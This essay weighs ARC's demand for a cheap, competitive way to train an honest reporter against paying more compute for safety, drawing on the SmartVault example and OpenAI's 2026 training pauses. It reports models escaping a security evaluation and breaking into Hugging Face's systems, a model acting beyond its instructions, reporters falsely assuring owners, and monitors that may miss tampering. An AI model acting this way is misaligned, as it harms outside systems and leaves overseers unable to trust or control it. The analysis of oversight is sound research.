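Suppose the missing experiment showed that IDA could train a robust reporter, but only if the whole system used five times the compute of the unaligned benchmark. ARC would still reject the method, because it wants a competitive one that needs little more compute than the benchmark. Murphy would advise developers to pay for the extra compute. ARC and Murphy might then agree about everything the reporter does and disagree only about whether anyone would pay for it.

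### Why one careful developer may not be enough

ARC wants a cheap method because, as Christiano and colleagues warn, someone else may build the unsafe system anyway. A developer that pays for an honest reporter can't make its rivals do the same.

Suppose five companies each build a powerful AI by an unsafe method, and each AI has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one company switches to a perfectly safe method, the chance falls to about 34 percent. If four switch, it is still 10 percent. The first company to switch pays the whole extra cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The benefit may be smaller if switching delays the company's AI and its customers move to the other four.

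These figures also suggest that an expensive method is worth having, since each company that adopts it lowers the risk by several points. This benefit doesn't count under ARC's rules, because ARC is looking for a method that works in the worst case.

The companies could all agree to pay, but the more the method costs, the harder such an agreement would be to maintain. A company that secretly skips a safeguard costing 5 percent extra gains very little, while one that skips a safeguard that multiplies the cost by five can train with five times as much compute on the same budget. ARC prefers a method that doesn't depend on coordination, and this incentive to cheat is a good reason for that preference.

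### The party on the yacht

Murphy thinks the vault is a poor example for this argument, and wrote a comic story to show why. The owner is on a friend's yacht when someone asks about the SmartVault, bought a couple of months earlier. The owner admits that it isn't going well. During two weeks away with a croquet league, the owner checked the vault's app, which showed a closed door and the diamond in its usual place, but came home to find the door wide open and the diamond gone.

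The friends burst out laughing. They had bought a vault that relied on debate, and the owner had told them they were wasting money by paying five times as much. SmartVault was the cheapest option, and the salesperson kept calling it the most competitive on the market.

The owner in the story only wants to keep one diamond, so it makes no difference if someone else protects another diamond better or sooner. A cheap vault that loses the diamond is no better than having no vault, and it costs more. If the ordinary vault costs $1 million, the safer one costs $5 million and the diamond is worth $100 million, the safer vault is worth the extra $4 million if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 4 percentage points.

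Murphy is right that the toy example doesn't justify the demand for a competitive method. But the story also partly supports ARC, because the owner had strong reason to buy the safer vault and still chose the cheap one. The good reviews came from people who had only just bought their vaults, and the app showed no problems. Buyers can easily compare prices but will struggle to distinguish an honest reporter from one that reports what they would believe anyway.

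Murphy accepts that competition could be very important outside the vault story. If leading laboratories believe they are racing to build the first AI that transforms society, and that one laboratory's gain is another's loss, then a safe method may have to be cheap and reduce the AI's abilities very little. Murphy's best guess is that ARC had this race in mind but never adjusted the story to fit it. This seems likely because Christiano and colleagues call the vault a simplified caricature of a difficulty they expect when AI takes on many important decisions.

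The demand would be reasonable if a vault's AI in the example could also break into other people's vaults, because the friends who paid five times as much would then have to care what their neighbors bought.

### Unsafe, or merely unsold

In ARC's counterexample to IDA, the reporter misses a theft when the compute budget is limited to slightly more than the benchmark's, which is a failure of safety. Christiano and colleagues set this limit to avoid a failure of adoption, since people might not use a method that needs more compute.

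| What the developer does | Result | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for enough compute | The reporter is honest, if compute was all it lacked | None |
| Uses IDA but stops at a small budget | The reporter answers that the diamond is safe after a theft | Safety |
| Builds the vault without a reporter | The vault may fake the video, and nobody can ask it about the diamond | Adoption |
| Keeps the diamond in a bank | This diamond is safe, but another developer may build the unsafe vault | Adoption, by someone else |

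Murphy replies that a well-designed scheme would insist on enough compute. This addresses the developer who stops at a small budget, but not the one who sees the price and builds the vault without a reporter. Stopping early may be more dangerous, because an under-resourced reporter gives the vault's owner false assurance, while an owner without a reporter at least knows that the video is the only evidence.

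ARC has a reasonable excuse for combining the two failures, because commercial pressure could easily turn one into the other. A manager could halve the assistants' budget, see no change in the reporter's training accuracy, and conclude that the company had been wasting money.

So IDA wouldn't solve the problem ARC set if it cost five times the benchmark, since ARC asked for a solution with a low cost. The cost wouldn't make IDA unsafe for a developer that paid it. An expensive solution would also help researchers because, as a reader of ARC's report pointed out, it is often easier to make an inefficient solution cheaper than to find a solution at all.

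### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

OpenAI's behavior in 2026 is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept delays for safety. In July its models escaped a security evaluation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run, and many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

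A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the pause and acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

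OpenAI did this while it was behind commercially. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue grew 18 percent to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Its rival Anthropic had quarterly revenue of more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. 刘 also mentions online commenters who suspected that the August pause was marketing, or a cover for training that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because customers wouldn't want one.

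In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases without stopping. This fits ARC's expectation that someone will carry on, although Anthropic's explanation, if correct, means it had no need to pause. An agreement to spend more on safety could fail even among well-meaning companies if each believed that its own cheaper safeguards were good enough.

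### A delay compared with a multiple

The pauses lasted two weeks and about eleven days. Even if both had stopped all of OpenAI's training, which they didn't, the company would have lost about 7 percent of a year's training. A method that takes five times the compute would turn a three-month training run into a fifteen-month run on the same hardware, and would do the same to the next model's run. A company might gladly accept pauses like these but refuse to use the slower method.

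Developers might be limited by compute as well as money. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of compute that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position would have to divert compute to the overseer from serving customers or training its next model.

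OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence about lasting costs. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between jobs. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools.

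This arrangement limits the compute needed for oversight by using the most compute-intensive overseer rarely, much as IDA might. Suppose the detectors add 2 percent to the model's compute, and the investigators examine 1 percent of its activity using 18 times as much compute as the model used for that activity. Oversight then adds 20 percent in total. The arrangement works only if the detectors pass on the right cases, and they may miss tampering that nobody understands.

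The 20 percent figure happens to match the extra cost that ARC once described as not too bad, but it applies to monitored inference, so monitoring could add less than 20 percent to the cost of developing a model. Paying five times the benchmark would add 400 percent. OpenAI's monitoring therefore suggests that a developer will pay a continuing cost near the size ARC had in mind, but it provides very little evidence about whether a developer would pay twenty times that.

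OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes another continuing burden on developers. The company believes they should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration. This requirement would mostly take up researchers' time and delay training, though a demanding enough safety case might also require more compute.

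OpenAI spent money on tighter safeguards after its models had visibly broken into other systems. An under-resourced reporter might give no such warning, because it would answer that everything was fine. A developer that reacts strongly to incidents could still refuse to spend five times as much to prevent a failure it had never seen.

### Whether an agreement could make them pay

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wanted shared rules so that cautious laboratories wouldn't fall behind. OpenAI said its September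 pause had come "at a real competitive cost." ARC demands a cheap method for a reason close to this, but OpenAI would have every laboratory accept the cost.

If an agreement made every laboratory pay five times as much, none would lose ground to another that had signed it. The agreement's limits might also lower the price, because an overseer has less to learn if the predictor is only slightly ahead of what assisted people can understand. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but two models with the same score might differ greatly in how much of their knowledge people could understand.

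Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit, an organisation to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also praises competition for driving progress and preventing concentrations of power, and notes that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. Those are reasons a company or a government might refuse to join.

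OpenAI has acknowledged that voluntary promises may not be enough. In a September essay, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Mink noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown* that the essay didn't specify what would trigger a pause or how long one would last. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that slowing down will require both government measures that change companies' incentives and collective action by the laboratories.

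Pachocki also argued that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI built by others (quoted in Willison, 2026). He considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he added that it must not excuse recklessness. The argument makes a high price harder to accept, because laboratories that paid five times as much for each model might have to defend against systems whose developers had paid nothing extra.

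Even a binding agreement would need a way to decide whether a safeguard was adequate. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so a robust reporter would be a natural requirement. But a company could present a reporter that had answered every test question correctly, and an inspector would be no better able than the vault's owner to tell whether the overseer who trained it had understood enough.
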